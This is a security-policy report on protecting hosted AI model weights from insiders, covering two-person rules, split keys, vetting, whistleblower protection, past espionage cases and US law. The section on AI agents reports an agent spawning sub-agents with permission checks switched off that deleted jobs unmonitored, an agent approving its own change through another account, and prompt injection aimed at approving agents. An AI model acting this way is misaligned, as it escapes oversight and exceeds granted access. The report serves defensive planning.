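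Wang's account is the most useful for a computing centre. She said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. According to her, the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department did not remove it when she told them she no longer needed it and asked them to. If her account is accurate, a routine permission review would have removed the access before the dispute. A dated removal request and a log of what she opened would help to show whether it is accurate.

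Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI had not disclosed its specific reasons by 9 October and METR declined to comment. An internal memo from an OpenAI research leader said that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included continued work with outside evaluators. But the researchers said their colleagues were now afraid to speak. That could happen even if all of OpenAI's accusations are true, because staff cannot see what the three did wrong. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by the end of October, twenty House Democrats had asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to protect whistleblowers.

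### Keeping protected disclosure apart from insider risk

The Department of Energy's Part 710 rules offer a partial model. They forbid officials to use the clearance process to retaliate against people who exercise their legal rights. When the department suspends someone's clearance, it must tell them they can ask the Inspector General to review whether the suspension was a reprisal for a protected disclosure. If that fails, they can appeal outside the department. However, asking for a review does not pause the clearance case, so someone suspended in reprisal could still spend months without access to their work.

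Federal law also protects employees of government contractors and grant recipients, which include most research universities, when they report serious wrongdoing connected with a federal contract or grant. The law lists who may receive these reports, including members of Congress, inspectors general and managers responsible for investigating misconduct. Outside AI evaluators and journalists are not on the list. A graduate student on a private fellowship may not count as an employee. A university that wants its researchers to feel safe raising concerns will have to write broader protection into its own policy.

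The office that receives complaints about the institution should be separate from the team that investigates insiders. A university ombudsman or audit office could take these complaints, and the security team should not be allowed to search logs to find out who complained. The written list of insider warning signs should describe acts, such as copying protected files, lending a password or hiding a foreign salary. The list should not include criticising the developer, signing an open letter or seeing a therapist.

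When the weights may be in danger, the centre should still cut off the person's access first, keep them on full pay, and give them written reasons within a few days. Someone outside their chain of command should check whether the person had recently raised a concern, and whether colleagues who did the same thing received the same treatment. OpenAI's critics would have had less to criticise if Korbak had received a letter that named the messages at issue.

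Hardly anyone needs to copy model weights to report a danger, so a policy can protect reports about a model's behaviour, a security fault or a broken promise and still treat any unauthorised copying of the weights as a breach, whatever the motive. Internal documents and test results are harder to handle because they can reveal both a hazard and a trade secret. The hosting agreement should name an outside evaluator who may receive such material and state what staff must remove before they send it.

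## Two-person rules for copying, moving and unlocking weights

A two-person rule requires two authorised people to take part in any sensitive act, such as copying the weights. It can stop copying before it starts, whereas monitoring detects copying already under way. The rule works even when nobody knows who is dishonest. An administrator bribed or blackmailed by a foreign service can't hand over the weights alone, and neither can a hacker who has stolen one administrator's password.

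### From missile keys to system administrators

The American military developed the two-person rule for nuclear weapons during the Cold War. In a Minuteman missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The Air Force also forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

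The military applies a similar rule to its most sensitive cryptographic keys. Two people handle them together, and the safe has two combination locks so that nobody can open it alone. John Walker, the Navy radio specialist who sold codes to the Soviet Union, had custody of such keys aboard a ship and could photograph them by himself. The Defense Department tightened its two-person requirements after his arrest.

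The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) promised a two-person rule for system administrators in 2013, after Edward Snowden, a contractor who worked as an administrator in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents. The agency drew up 40 security measures, including two-person access to its data centres. In June 2015, it told Congress that it had completed 34 of them.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General examined seven of the 40 and found much less progress, according to its report *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016). The NSA had implemented two of the seven and partly implemented two more, including two-person access, but had not effectively implemented the other three. The auditors found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited, so anyone in the room could reach the equipment.

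One of those three sites was a laboratory at North Carolina State University, where the NSA was a tenant. A university that hosts frontier weights would have a similar arrangement with the developer, and each side could easily assume that the other had locked the racks. The hosting agreement should specify who locks the racks and who checks that they are locked.

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General also found that the NSA had not known at the start how many people held administrator-level privileges. The agency had tracked them in a manually kept spreadsheet that it no longer had. It then made some users reapply for their privileges, but the total rose steadily afterwards. A centre should count its administrators before it writes a two-person rule, because each unnecessary administrator is one more person who could help an insider get around the rule.

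NSA officials replied that they had acted urgently after the breach and that no single measure could remove the risk. That is a fair defence of the first few months, but the problem lasted for years. In July 2018, the agency's inspector general reported that it had not carried out its plans for multi-person access to data centres and equipment rooms, according to a Daily Beast article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list. Defense One (2019) reported that the inspector general was still criticising the same weakness a year later. If an agency with the NSA's money and motivation struggled for six years, a university should first make the rule work for a few actions.

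### Presence, approval, split keys and separate duties

The oldest form of the rule requires two people to be in the room, each able to see what the other is doing. It suits work on hardware, because software can't stop someone from physically tampering with a machine.

A two-person rule for commands usually takes the form of dual authorization, in which the system holds a request until another authorized person approves it. The approval must cover the exact command and files, or the requester could get approval to copy a harmless test file and then substitute the weights.

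A centre can also split a decryption key among several custodians so that, for example, any two of five can rebuild it. In the standard method, published by the cryptographer Adi Shamir in 1979, software treats the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. It chooses a random slope for the line and gives each custodian one point on it. Any two custodians can work out the line, and therefore the key, from their points, but one custodian alone learns nothing about the key because a single point is compatible with every possible key.

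A split key is vulnerable when two custodians combine their shares to rebuild it. If they do this on an ordinary computer, whoever controls that computer can copy the key. They can instead combine the shares inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them.

Software changes require separation of duties, so the person who writes a change cannot also deploy it. The two people can work at different times, but the reviewer should digitally sign the version they read, and the system should run only signed versions. Otherwise, the author could alter the code after the review.

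### Applying the rule to seven acts

| Act | Form of the rule | What the other person checks |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting weights | Split key in a hardware module | The program asking for the key is the approved serving software |
| Exporting files | Two approvals | The destination, the exact files and the developer's consent |
| Changing access lists | Two approvals, one from outside the administrators' team | The new person has passed vetting and needs the access |
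| Running new code beside the weights | Separate author and deployer | The code matches the version that passed review |
| Opening a rack | Two people present | The technician touches only the machine on the work order |
| Replacing a disk | Two people present | Serial numbers match, and the old disk goes to destruction |
| Restoring a backup | Two approvals | The destination is protected, and no old accounts come back |

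Two-person approval is awkward for decryption because the model has to restart after a crash, which may happen at night. If two custodians have to approve every restart, somebody will eventually save the key in a script to avoid waking them. The hardware module can instead release the key automatically to software with an approved signature, so the centre needs two custodians only to change which software is approved.

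An approver can check where an export is going, but a limit on network speed protects the weights even if the approver makes a mistake. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for hardware to cap the data leaving the machines that hold the weights, with larger transfers made on encrypted physical media. At a cap of one megabyte per second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 23 days to copy out. A legitimate transfer of that size would go on a physical drive, which two people can watch.

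The access list needs the most protection because anyone who controls it can get around the two-person rule for copying, moving and unlocking weights. An administrator who can add approvers without a second person's consent could create a spare account, make it an approver, and use it to approve their own requests.

Rules on new code are the hardest for researchers to work under. Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding beside the weights, and require all code to be tested and signed before it runs there. But people who study a model's internals normally type a command, look at the result and type another. They could develop their programs on a published model of similar design, then submit the finished version for review. This would slow them down and probably make some experiments impractical.

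Disks and backups are easy to overlook because staff replace and restore them as routine maintenance. A supplier may expect the centre to return a failed disk under warranty, so the centre should negotiate the right to keep it. RAND advises organisations to encrypt weights and keep regular backups in secure locations. But an administrator who restores a backup to a less protected machine has in effect exported the weights. Restoring an old access list can also revive the accounts of people who have left.

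Any administrator on duty should be able to stop the model by cutting a connection or shutting a machine down without a second person's approval, since this is usually the safe response to an emergency involving model weights. Dual authorization can be dangerous when somebody has to act immediately, and the federal guidance that Thiergart and colleagues build on warns about this for public safety. Restarting the service or unlocking the files should still take two people.

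### What Anthropic and the SL5 draft require

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, lists two-party authorization among more than 100 security controls the company adopted for its more capable models. According to a longer account from Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason. Another person must approve the request, and the permission expires automatically. In February 2026, Anthropic described the same approval requirement along with other limits, including a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts.

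Anthropic's ASL-3 standard leaves "sophisticated" insiders out of scope, defining them as people who have access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. All 24 of the example centre's administrators would fit that definition. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still listed two-party approval and left such insiders out of scope, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. The company redacted caveats on six of the ten controls it listed, so outsiders cannot tell whether two-party approval is one of the six.

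A host therefore should not assume that copying a developer's approval system will protect it against a corrupt administrator. It may still have to copy the system, because a developer can make this a condition of running its models. Anthropic requires outside partners that run its models to have controls equivalent to its own, including multi-person code review, protection against insiders, and approval of access for model deployments.

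Thiergart and colleagues want a two-person rule that requires a SenL-5 custodian to take part and is enforced by cryptography or an approval system. They leave each organisation to list the commands the rule covers. The federal text they reproduce also suggests rotating approval duties to make collusion harder.

### The example centre's 276 pairs

The example centre's 24 administrators can form 276 different pairs (24 × 23 ÷ 2). If only one administrator is corrupt, 23 of those pairs include that person, but none has two corrupt members, so every improper request reaches an honest colleague.

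If two administrators are corrupt, only one of the 276 possible pairs includes both of them. But if people can choose their own approver, the two will choose each other every time, and the rule gives no protection against them.

The system can make collusion much harder by choosing the approver at random. With 23 eligible approvers, a corrupt requester has a 1 in 23 chance, about 4%, of drawing their accomplice on any one request. Random assignment alone only delays a pair who can keep making requests, because their chance of at least one match rises to about 36% over ten requests (1 − (22/23)^10).

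The delay becomes useful when honest approvers report the requests they refuse. The table shows the pair's chance of success within ten requests, assuming that honest approvers refuse every improper request and that the centre suspends the requester's access after the first report.

| How often honest approvers report a refusal | Chance that the corrupt pair succeeds |
|---|---|
| Never | 36% |
| One time in ten | 24% |
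| Half the time | 8% |
| Always | 4% |

Approvers do not have to report every refusal, since reporting half of them achieves most of the reduction in risk. The system can make reporting easier by sending each refusal to the security team automatically, so that nobody has to decide whether to report a colleague. It should also keep the same approver when someone cancels and resubmits a request. Otherwise, a thief could keep resubmitting until the system assigned their accomplice.

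These figures assume that honest approvers read what they approve. If they approve one request in ten without reading it, a lone thief has a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try. That is more than twice the chance two conspirators have against attentive approvers who report every refusal. A centre should probably worry about inattentive approvers before conspiracies.

Two corrupt administrators should be much rarer than one. If each of the 24 administrators had an independent 1% chance of being corrupt, which is deliberately pessimistic, there would be a 21% chance of at least one being corrupt and a 2.4% chance of two or more. But corruption isn't always independent. Marta Velazquez recruited her fellow student Ana Montes to spy for Cuba, and an agent inside a computing centre could try to recruit a colleague in the same way.

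Having fewer administrators makes it less likely that any of them is corrupt, but if two are, the random draw is more likely to pair them. In a group of six with two corrupt members, a corrupt requester would have a one-in-five chance of drawing the other as approver. A small centre could also draw approvers from its security staff, or ask the developer to supply one.

### How the rule fails in practice

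Approvers stop reading requests carefully when there are too many. If the example centre required approval for every privileged command and each of its 24 administrators issued ten a day, their colleagues would have 240 requests to review daily. The records would show approvals given within seconds, identical reasons pasted into the form, and approvers who had not refused a request in a year. The best remedy is to apply the rule to fewer acts. The centre can also test approvers by occasionally sending them improper requests and counting how many they catch.

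Most centres keep an emergency account that bypasses normal approval in case the approval system breaks, but somebody will eventually use it to save time. The centre should be suspicious if the account is active when nothing has broken, or if its password stays the same after use. Keeping the password in a safe with two locks restores the two-person rule. Every use of the account should also alert someone outside the administrators' team.

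Shared credentials let one person both make a request and approve it. Sophos, a security company, says in a blog post that Snowden tricked colleagues into giving him their login details. Snowden has denied tricking them, but the method would defeat any approval system that relies on passwords alone. Possible signs of sharing include a request and its approval coming from the same laptop, or an approval arriving while the approver is on a plane. A physical security key that each approver has to touch makes casual sharing harder, though people can still lend the key.

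A lone administrator on a night shift cannot follow the two-person rule without outside help. They will phone a sleeping colleague, who approves the request without checking it, or use the emergency account. A cluster of late-night approvals with paperwork filed the next morning is a likely sign of this. Most exports and disk replacements can wait until daytime, and an on-call approver at another site can handle the rest. Choosing the approver at random gives less protection even on a shift of four, because a corrupt requester with one accomplice on the shift has a 1 in 3 chance of drawing that person.

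Some approvers are too junior to object. A doctoral student, for example, will rarely refuse a request from their thesis supervisor. Others may not understand the command they are approving, which is why the Air Force requires both people to be able to recognise a wrong step. If junior approvers refuse requests from their peers but never from senior staff, the rule is not working. Approvers should come from outside the requester's chain of command and be able to refuse without giving a reason, and managers should not learn who refused.

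### AI agents with staff credentials

An AI agent is a program in which a model issues its own commands to carry out tasks, often through the account of the person who started it. If an administrator submits a request and an agent approves it with a colleague's credentials, the log will show two names even if the colleague doesn't know about the request and only one person has made a decision.

The agent's judgement is not independent either. It reads the request, and a dishonest requester can write text designed to persuade it or hide instructions in an attached file. The requester may also have access to the same model and can test different wordings on it until one is approved. A human approver is harder to test in advance and might question the requester in person. If agents built on the same model handle both the request and the approval, a flaw in that model can affect both.

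Agents can cause trouble without a dishonest person directing them. Anthropic disclosed that an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. According to rud.is, old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic's monitoring did not cover these agents, so staff learned about them only from the damage. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. In a British government safety test in July 2026, an agent used another account under its control to approve its own change to somebody else's software.

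Staff rules often fail to cover AI models. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, point out that most government insider programmes define an insider as a person, even though AI models now have authorised access to sensitive systems. They recommend testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and limiting what they can do if both fail. They also acknowledge that a model's bad behaviour in a laboratory test does not prove it will behave the same way at work.

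A hosting facility should give every agent its own account, linked to the person responsible for that agent. Agents could submit requests but never approve them. The responsible person could not approve their agent's requests either, because that would again leave the decision to one person. For the seven acts in the table, a human approver should confirm each request by touching a physical key that an agent cannot operate.

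An AI reviewer can still be useful alongside the two people. Anthropic uses its Claude model to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files. An AI reviewer can read every line at any hour, and may detect a changed destination that a tired administrator misses. It should be able to block a request or send it to the security team, but its approval should not count as one of the two required approvals.

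## Insider cases at research institutions

No public test has measured how well vetting or two-person approval protects model weights, so the nearest substitute is to examine what would have stopped past insider cases. None of the main cases here is a known theft of frontier weights. Eight happened at laboratories, universities and research agencies, and three at AI companies.

### Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

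Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen with a Q clearance, worked on nuclear weapons simulation codes at Los Alamos. In 1993 and 1994 he moved a large collection of codes and data from the laboratory's classified network to an unclassified one and copied much of it to portable tapes, using a colleague's tape drive. He made another tape in 1997. The files totaled roughly 800 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a 2-terabyte model.

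The FBI found the transfers only in March 1999, during a separate investigation into the suspected leak of a warhead design to China. It could have looked at Lee's computer earlier, because he had signed a form in 1995 that let the laboratory monitor it, but agents believed they needed a court order. A hosting facility should know in advance which monitoring consents it has on file.

In December 1999 a grand jury indicted Lee on 59 counts, many of which carried a possible life sentence. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, although prosecutors never charged him with giving secrets to anyone. The case then collapsed, partly because an FBI agent admitted giving inaccurate testimony at an earlier bail hearing. Lee pleaded guilty in September 2000 to one count of unlawfully keeping national defence information. The judge sentenced him to the 278 days he had already served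 and apologised to him in court. Lee said he had thrown the missing tapes away, and investigators never recovered them.

Lee also sued the government over leaks of his personal information to the press. In 2006 the government agreed to pay $895,000, and five news organisations added $750,000. The investigation and prosecution surely cost much more.

The laboratory mostly lost trust. Asian American academic groups urged scholars not to take jobs at the weapons laboratories, and the Department of Energy's polygraph programme grew out of the same alarm about Chinese spying. Lee's conduct was not harmless, since he had moved weapons codes to a network where they did not belong, but the government charged him as if it could prove far more. A university that overcharged an administrator in the same way could lose a good part of its research staff.

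Jessica Quintana's case at Los Alamos involved much less planning. She was 22, had a Q clearance, and worked for a contractor scanning old weapons documents into a digital archive. In October 2006 local police went to her home after a report of a disturbance and found several hundred pages of classified material, on paper and on a USB drive. Her lawyer said she had taken the work home to catch up. She pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for removing classified material and got two years' probation.

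The Department of Energy's inspector general examined the laboratory as well as Quintana, and found computer ports that staff should have disabled and unlocked classified computer racks. The department proposed fines of $3.3 million against the two contractors that had run the laboratory, a much heavier penalty than Quintana faced for taking the files.

Pedro Leonardo Mascheroni, an Argentine-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos from 1979 to 1988 with a Q clearance. Two decades after he left, he offered to help Venezuela build nuclear weapons. The supposed Venezuelan official he dealt with was an undercover FBI agent, and the American government did not accuse Venezuela of any involvement. Mascheroni pleaded guilty to offences that included passing on Restricted Data, and in 2015 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison. His wife, who had worked at the laboratory as a technical writer,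 was sentenced to a year and a day. Mascheroni drew on what he knew, which closing his accounts in 1988 could not have erased. Hosts of AI models have an advantage over weapons laboratories here, because nobody can memorise the weights of a large model.

Roy Lynn Oakley, a labourer with a security clearance, worked for the contractor cleaning up a former uranium enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. He took pieces of the old enrichment equipment and looked for a French buyer. In January 2007 he tried to sell them for $200,000 to an FBI agent posing as a representative of France. He pleaded guilty to disclosing Restricted Data and in 2009 received a six-year sentence, longer than Mascheroni's, although he had no scientific role.

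### Russian intelligence at European universities

Two Russian researchers, one in Denmark and one in Germany, passed on information from or about their own fields without needing to break into anything.

One man worked at the Technical University of Denmark and for a Danish fuel-cell company. In May 2021 a court in Aalborg convicted him of supplying information about Danish energy technology to Russian intelligence for money. It sentenced him to three years in prison and ordered him expelled from Denmark. He admitted contact with a Russian but denied that the material was secret.

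The second was a research assistant and doctoral student at the University of Augsburg. He met an officer of Russia's foreign intelligence service, who worked under cover at the consulate in Munich, and gave him information about European rocket development for a total of €2,500. Much of the information was publicly available. A Munich court gave the student a one-year suspended sentence in April 2022 for working as an agent of a foreign intelligence service. The authorities have said little about how they found either man.

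The German court's light sentence fits what he handed over, but the Russian officer probably valued the relationship more than the documents. Selling public papers resembles the small first favour that RAND described as grounds for later blackmail, and in this case it happened at an ordinary university.

A guest researcher at the university in Tromsø, in northern Norway, used a false identity. He joined as an unpaid visitor to work on Arctic security, posing as a Brazilian named José Assis Giammaria. Norway's security service arrested him in October 2022 and identified him as Mikhail Mikushin, an officer of Russian military intelligence. Prosecutors accused him of illegal intelligence work, and he later admitted his real name. The case never went to trial because Norway released him in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

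Mikushin had earned degrees at two Canadian universities under the false name, and a Canadian professor had recommended him. A university that followed Florida's rules and contacted every place he had studied would have confirmed that the degrees were genuine. To expose him, someone would have had to ask what he had done before Canada and get an answer from Brazil. Very few universities would do that for an unpaid guest.

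### Cryptocurrency on research supercomputers

Mining cryptocurrency means running large numbers of calculations in the hope of earning digital coins. It is most profitable when someone else pays for the computer and the electricity, so research supercomputers are tempting. Cases of insiders mining on them show what an insider can run on a machine before anyone intervenes, although the people involved are rarely spies.

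In early 2018 Jonathan Khoo, an IT contractor at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, changed programs on two of its supercomputers to mine cryptocurrency for himself. According to the Australian Federal Police, he earned about A$9,400 and used about A$76,000 worth of computing. He pleaded guilty to unauthorised modification of data. In September 2020 a court gave him a 15-month sentence to serve in the community, with 300 hours of unpaid work.

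The National Science Foundation's inspector general described a similar case in the United States in 2014. A researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine between $8,000 and $10,000 worth of bitcoin, at a cost of more than $150,000 in computing time. The universities closed the accounts, and the foundation suspended the researcher from federal funding. In 2018, security staff at the nuclear weapons centre in Sarov, Russia, caught several engineers connecting a supercomputer to the internet to mine cryptocurrency. A court later fined one of them 450,000 roubles.

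The American researcher needed only an ordinary account and some computing time, which would not have been enough to copy weights from a centre with strict file permissions. Khoo's case is more worrying because someone who can change the programs on a supercomputer and leave them running for weeks could also add one that reads the weights.

### Three cases at AI companies

#### Linwei Ding at Google

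Google hired Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, as a software engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, and gave him access to confidential documents for that job. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. Meanwhile, he was negotiating to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founding another. The documents described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips together. The trade secrets in the case did not include model weights.

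The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*, which announced the first indictment in March 2024, alleges that the defendant pasted text from Google's files into a notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which kept him from being caught by software that looks for confidential files leaving the network. It also alleges that he let a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. Neither method would get a multi-terabyte model out of a facility, but the badge scan would undermine any monitoring that relies on knowing who is in the building.

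The same indictment alleged that he spent almost five months in China from October 2022 and attended investor meetings there. It said Google learned that he had presented himself at a Beijing conference as the head of a start-up, and then found the uploads in December 2023, about seven months after the last one.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade secret convictions stood. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

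On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. He also received two years of supervised release and was ordered to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The United States then sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

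#### The recording device at OpenAI

The allegations in the OpenAI case are still unproven. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who had worked there as an engineer since July 2025, of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Staff found it on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the company then installed a camera, which filmed Alfozan entering the room without authorization and checking behind the television. OpenAI dismissed him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October.

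A man suspected of wanting to eavesdrop on OpenAI is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, an offense that carries up to five years in prison, according to B.T.'s *Mand mistænkt for at ville aflytte OpenAI skal forblive anholdt* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

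Judge Alex Tse first kept Alfozan in custody, citing the Saudi government's offer to pay his bail and the one-way tickets it had bought for his family. On 24 November, Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors asked the court the next day to send Alfozan back to jail, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports that a hearing on the request was set for 3 December.

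Prosecutors now say they have found dozens of recordings, some with AI-generated transcripts that Alfozan had sorted by date and content, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). They also say he exchanged messages about AI with a member of the Saudi royal family. Even if true, these claims do not establish that he recorded anything for Saudi Arabia. Until a court decides the rest, a facility should treat the case only as evidence that someone could reach a sensitive room unnoticed.

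#### Mythos Preview and a contractor

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit software flaws. Press reports that month said a small group of unauthorised users had reached the model through a contractor's system, and Anthropic said it was investigating. There is no public sign that they obtained the weights, and no criminal charges appear to have followed. The users could query the model, which is the same access that most of the example centre's 400 insiders would have. Vetting a contractor's engineers does little good if unvetted people can also use the contractor's login.

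### Which checks would have stopped them

The last four columns of the table are judgements made with hindsight, and another reader could reasonably disagree with several of them. "Full clearance" means a Q-level investigation. For the two unresolved cases, the judgements assume that the allegations or reports are accurate.

| Case | Screening passed | How it came to light | Charge and outcome | Criminal record check | Full clearance | Continuous vetting | Two-person rule |
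|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee, weapons-code physicist | Q clearance | FBI inquiry into another matter | 59 counts; guilty plea to one, 278 days served | No | No, he had one | No | Probably, on exports |
| Quintana, contract archivist | Q clearance | Police call to her home | Removing classified material; probation | No | No, she had one | Unlikely | Probably, for the USB drive |
| Mascheroni, former physicist | Q clearance while employed | FBI sting | Passing on Restricted Data; 5 years | No | No, he had held one | No, he had left | No |
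| Oakley, contract labourer | Security clearance | FBI sting | Disclosing Restricted Data; 6 years | No | No, he had a clearance | Unlikely | Probably |
| Researcher in Denmark | University and company hiring | Security service | Helping foreign intelligence; 3 years | No | Only by excluding foreigners | Unlikely | No |
| Research assistant in Augsburg | University hiring | Security service | Agent activity; 1 year suspended | No | Only by excluding foreigners | Unlikely | No |
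| Mikushin, guest in Tromsø | References and real degrees | Security service | Illegal intelligence work; exchanged before trial | No | Yes | Unlikely | No |
| Khoo, IT contractor | Not public | The agency reported it to police | Modifying data; community sentence | Unlikely | Unlikely | No | Probably, on new code |
| Ding, Google engineer | Company hiring | Google learned of his start-up | 14 counts, seven upheld; a year less a day | No | Only by excluding foreigners | Possibly, through travel | Only if it covered bulk copying |
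| Alfozan, OpenAI engineer | Company hiring | Staff found the device | Interception; case pending | No | Only by excluding foreigners | Possibly, through foreign contacts | Only if it covered the room |
| Mythos Preview users | Not public | Press reports | No known charge | Unknown | Unknown | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Criminal record checks have the worst results of any check in the table. Nothing public suggests that any of these people had a record that would have kept them out, yet this is the check most universities buy. It may well keep out thieves and violent people who never appear in a table like this, but it is the wrong check to rely on for protecting weights.

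A clearance appears to work better, mostly because of its citizenship rule. Four of the people in the table had already passed a clearance investigation. Four more would have failed only because they were foreign, and a rule that excludes them also excludes every honest foreign researcher. Mikushin's is the only lie that a full investigation would probably have uncovered, since investigators look for people who knew the applicant years earlier.

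Two-person rules would probably have stopped Lee, Quintana, Oakley and Khoo, who all had to do something to a file, program or object that belonged to the institution. They would not have stopped Mascheroni and the two Russian researchers, who passed on things they knew or were entitled to read. Stealing weights looks much more like the first group of cases, because a thief has to copy a very large file from a known machine. Two-person rules should therefore work better for weights than they would have across these cases as a whole.

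At best, continuous vetting might have helped in these cases. The American version searches official records, which would not show a few hundred euros in cash or a conversation at a consulate. Ding's long stay in China is the warning sign it was most likely to have picked up, but someone would still have had to connect the trip with his second job, which Google did not find out about until it heard about the conference.

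#### Why eleven cases are weak evidence

Eleven cases are too few to estimate any success rate. Like PERSEREC's lists of spies, the table leaves out undetected insiders and applicants whom an investigation turned away. The insiders it includes were often caught by luck. Police found Quintana's papers while responding to an unrelated call, and the FBI found Lee's transfers while looking for a different leak. Two of the cases were stings in which the FBI supplied the buyer, so they don't show whether a foreign state would have bought what the person was selling.

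### When the charge is about a form

Prosecutors have charged some researchers without alleging theft. Turab Lookman, a physicist at Los Alamos, denied to a counterintelligence officer that a Chinese government programme had recruited him. He pleaded guilty in January 2020 to making a false statement, and a judge gave him five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. The case did not establish that he had passed secrets to China, and a conviction for a false statement is little evidence of what, if anything, left the laboratory.

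Other prosecutions of this kind failed. Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, was charged with hiding a post at a Beijing university while working on NASA grants. The jury could not agree, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021, about 19 months after his arrest. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology of leaving Chinese ties off a grant application. They dropped the case about a year later, in January 2022, after the Department of Energy indicated that its form had not required him to list them.

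Both cases came out of the Justice Department's China Initiative, which the department ended in February 2022 after complaints that it treated researchers of Chinese descent as suspects. Undisclosed foreign posts are a warning sign, as Ding's were, but a wrong answer is evidence only if the question was clear. A host should ask about "any paid or unpaid position, anywhere, in the past ten years", keep a copy of the form, and let people correct an omission before treating it as a lie.

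### Laws that cover copied weights

No American statute is written specifically for the theft of model weights, so prosecutors would have to use laws that Congress wrote for other things.

| Law | What prosecutors must prove | Usual maximum per count | Weak point for hosted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (18 U.S.C. 1832) | The person took or copied a secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing or intending that it would harm the owner | 10 years | The owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret |
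| Economic espionage (18 U.S.C. 1831) | The person knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent | 15 years | Intent is hard to prove |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (18 U.S.C. 1030) | The person got into a computer or files that were off limits to them | 5 years | It may not cover someone whose account could already read the weights |
| Export Control Reform Act | The person wilfully exported controlled technology without a licence | 20 years | Depends on whether the model is controlled at the time |
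| Espionage Act (18 U.S.C. 793) | The person unlawfully kept or passed on national defence information | 10 years | Hard to apply to a company's unclassified model |
| Atomic Energy Act | The person misused Restricted Data | Life | Applies only if the weights contain such data |

Trade secret law is the natural choice. Unpublished weights are valuable because competitors do not have them, which is close to the legal definition of a trade secret. The definition also requires the owner to take reasonable measures to protect the secret, and a hosting facility can weaken that part of the case. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he copied did not legally qualify as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury disagreed, but the same argument would be much stronger if the example centre had let 324 people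 read the weights as an ordinary shared dataset.

File permissions also affect whether copying weights violates the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in exchange for a bribe did not violate the Act, because he was allowed to use that database for his work. An administrator who is entitled to open the weight files and copies them for a bad reason could make the same defence, but a student who breaks out of a query-only account could not. Narrow permissions therefore stop most people from copying the weights and make it easier to prosecute anyone who does.

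An insider who publishes the weights out of conviction may be hard to prosecute under the trade secret statute, because prosecutors must show that the person meant to benefit someone economically. They could argue that everyone who downloads the model benefits, including the developer's competitors, while the defence would argue that the aim was political. No court seems to have decided this for model weights, and a host should not assume that the law will deter such a person. The statute also protects someone who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime, and such a report would seldom require copying the weights.

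Sergey Aleynikov, a programmer at Goldman Sachs, copied part of the bank's trading software in 2009 as he was leaving for another firm. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction in 2012, partly because the trade secret law then covered only products meant for sale, and the bank used its software internally. Congress widened the law that December to include things used in commerce. The change helps prosecutors in cases of stolen model weights, since developers normally sell access to a model rather than the model itself.

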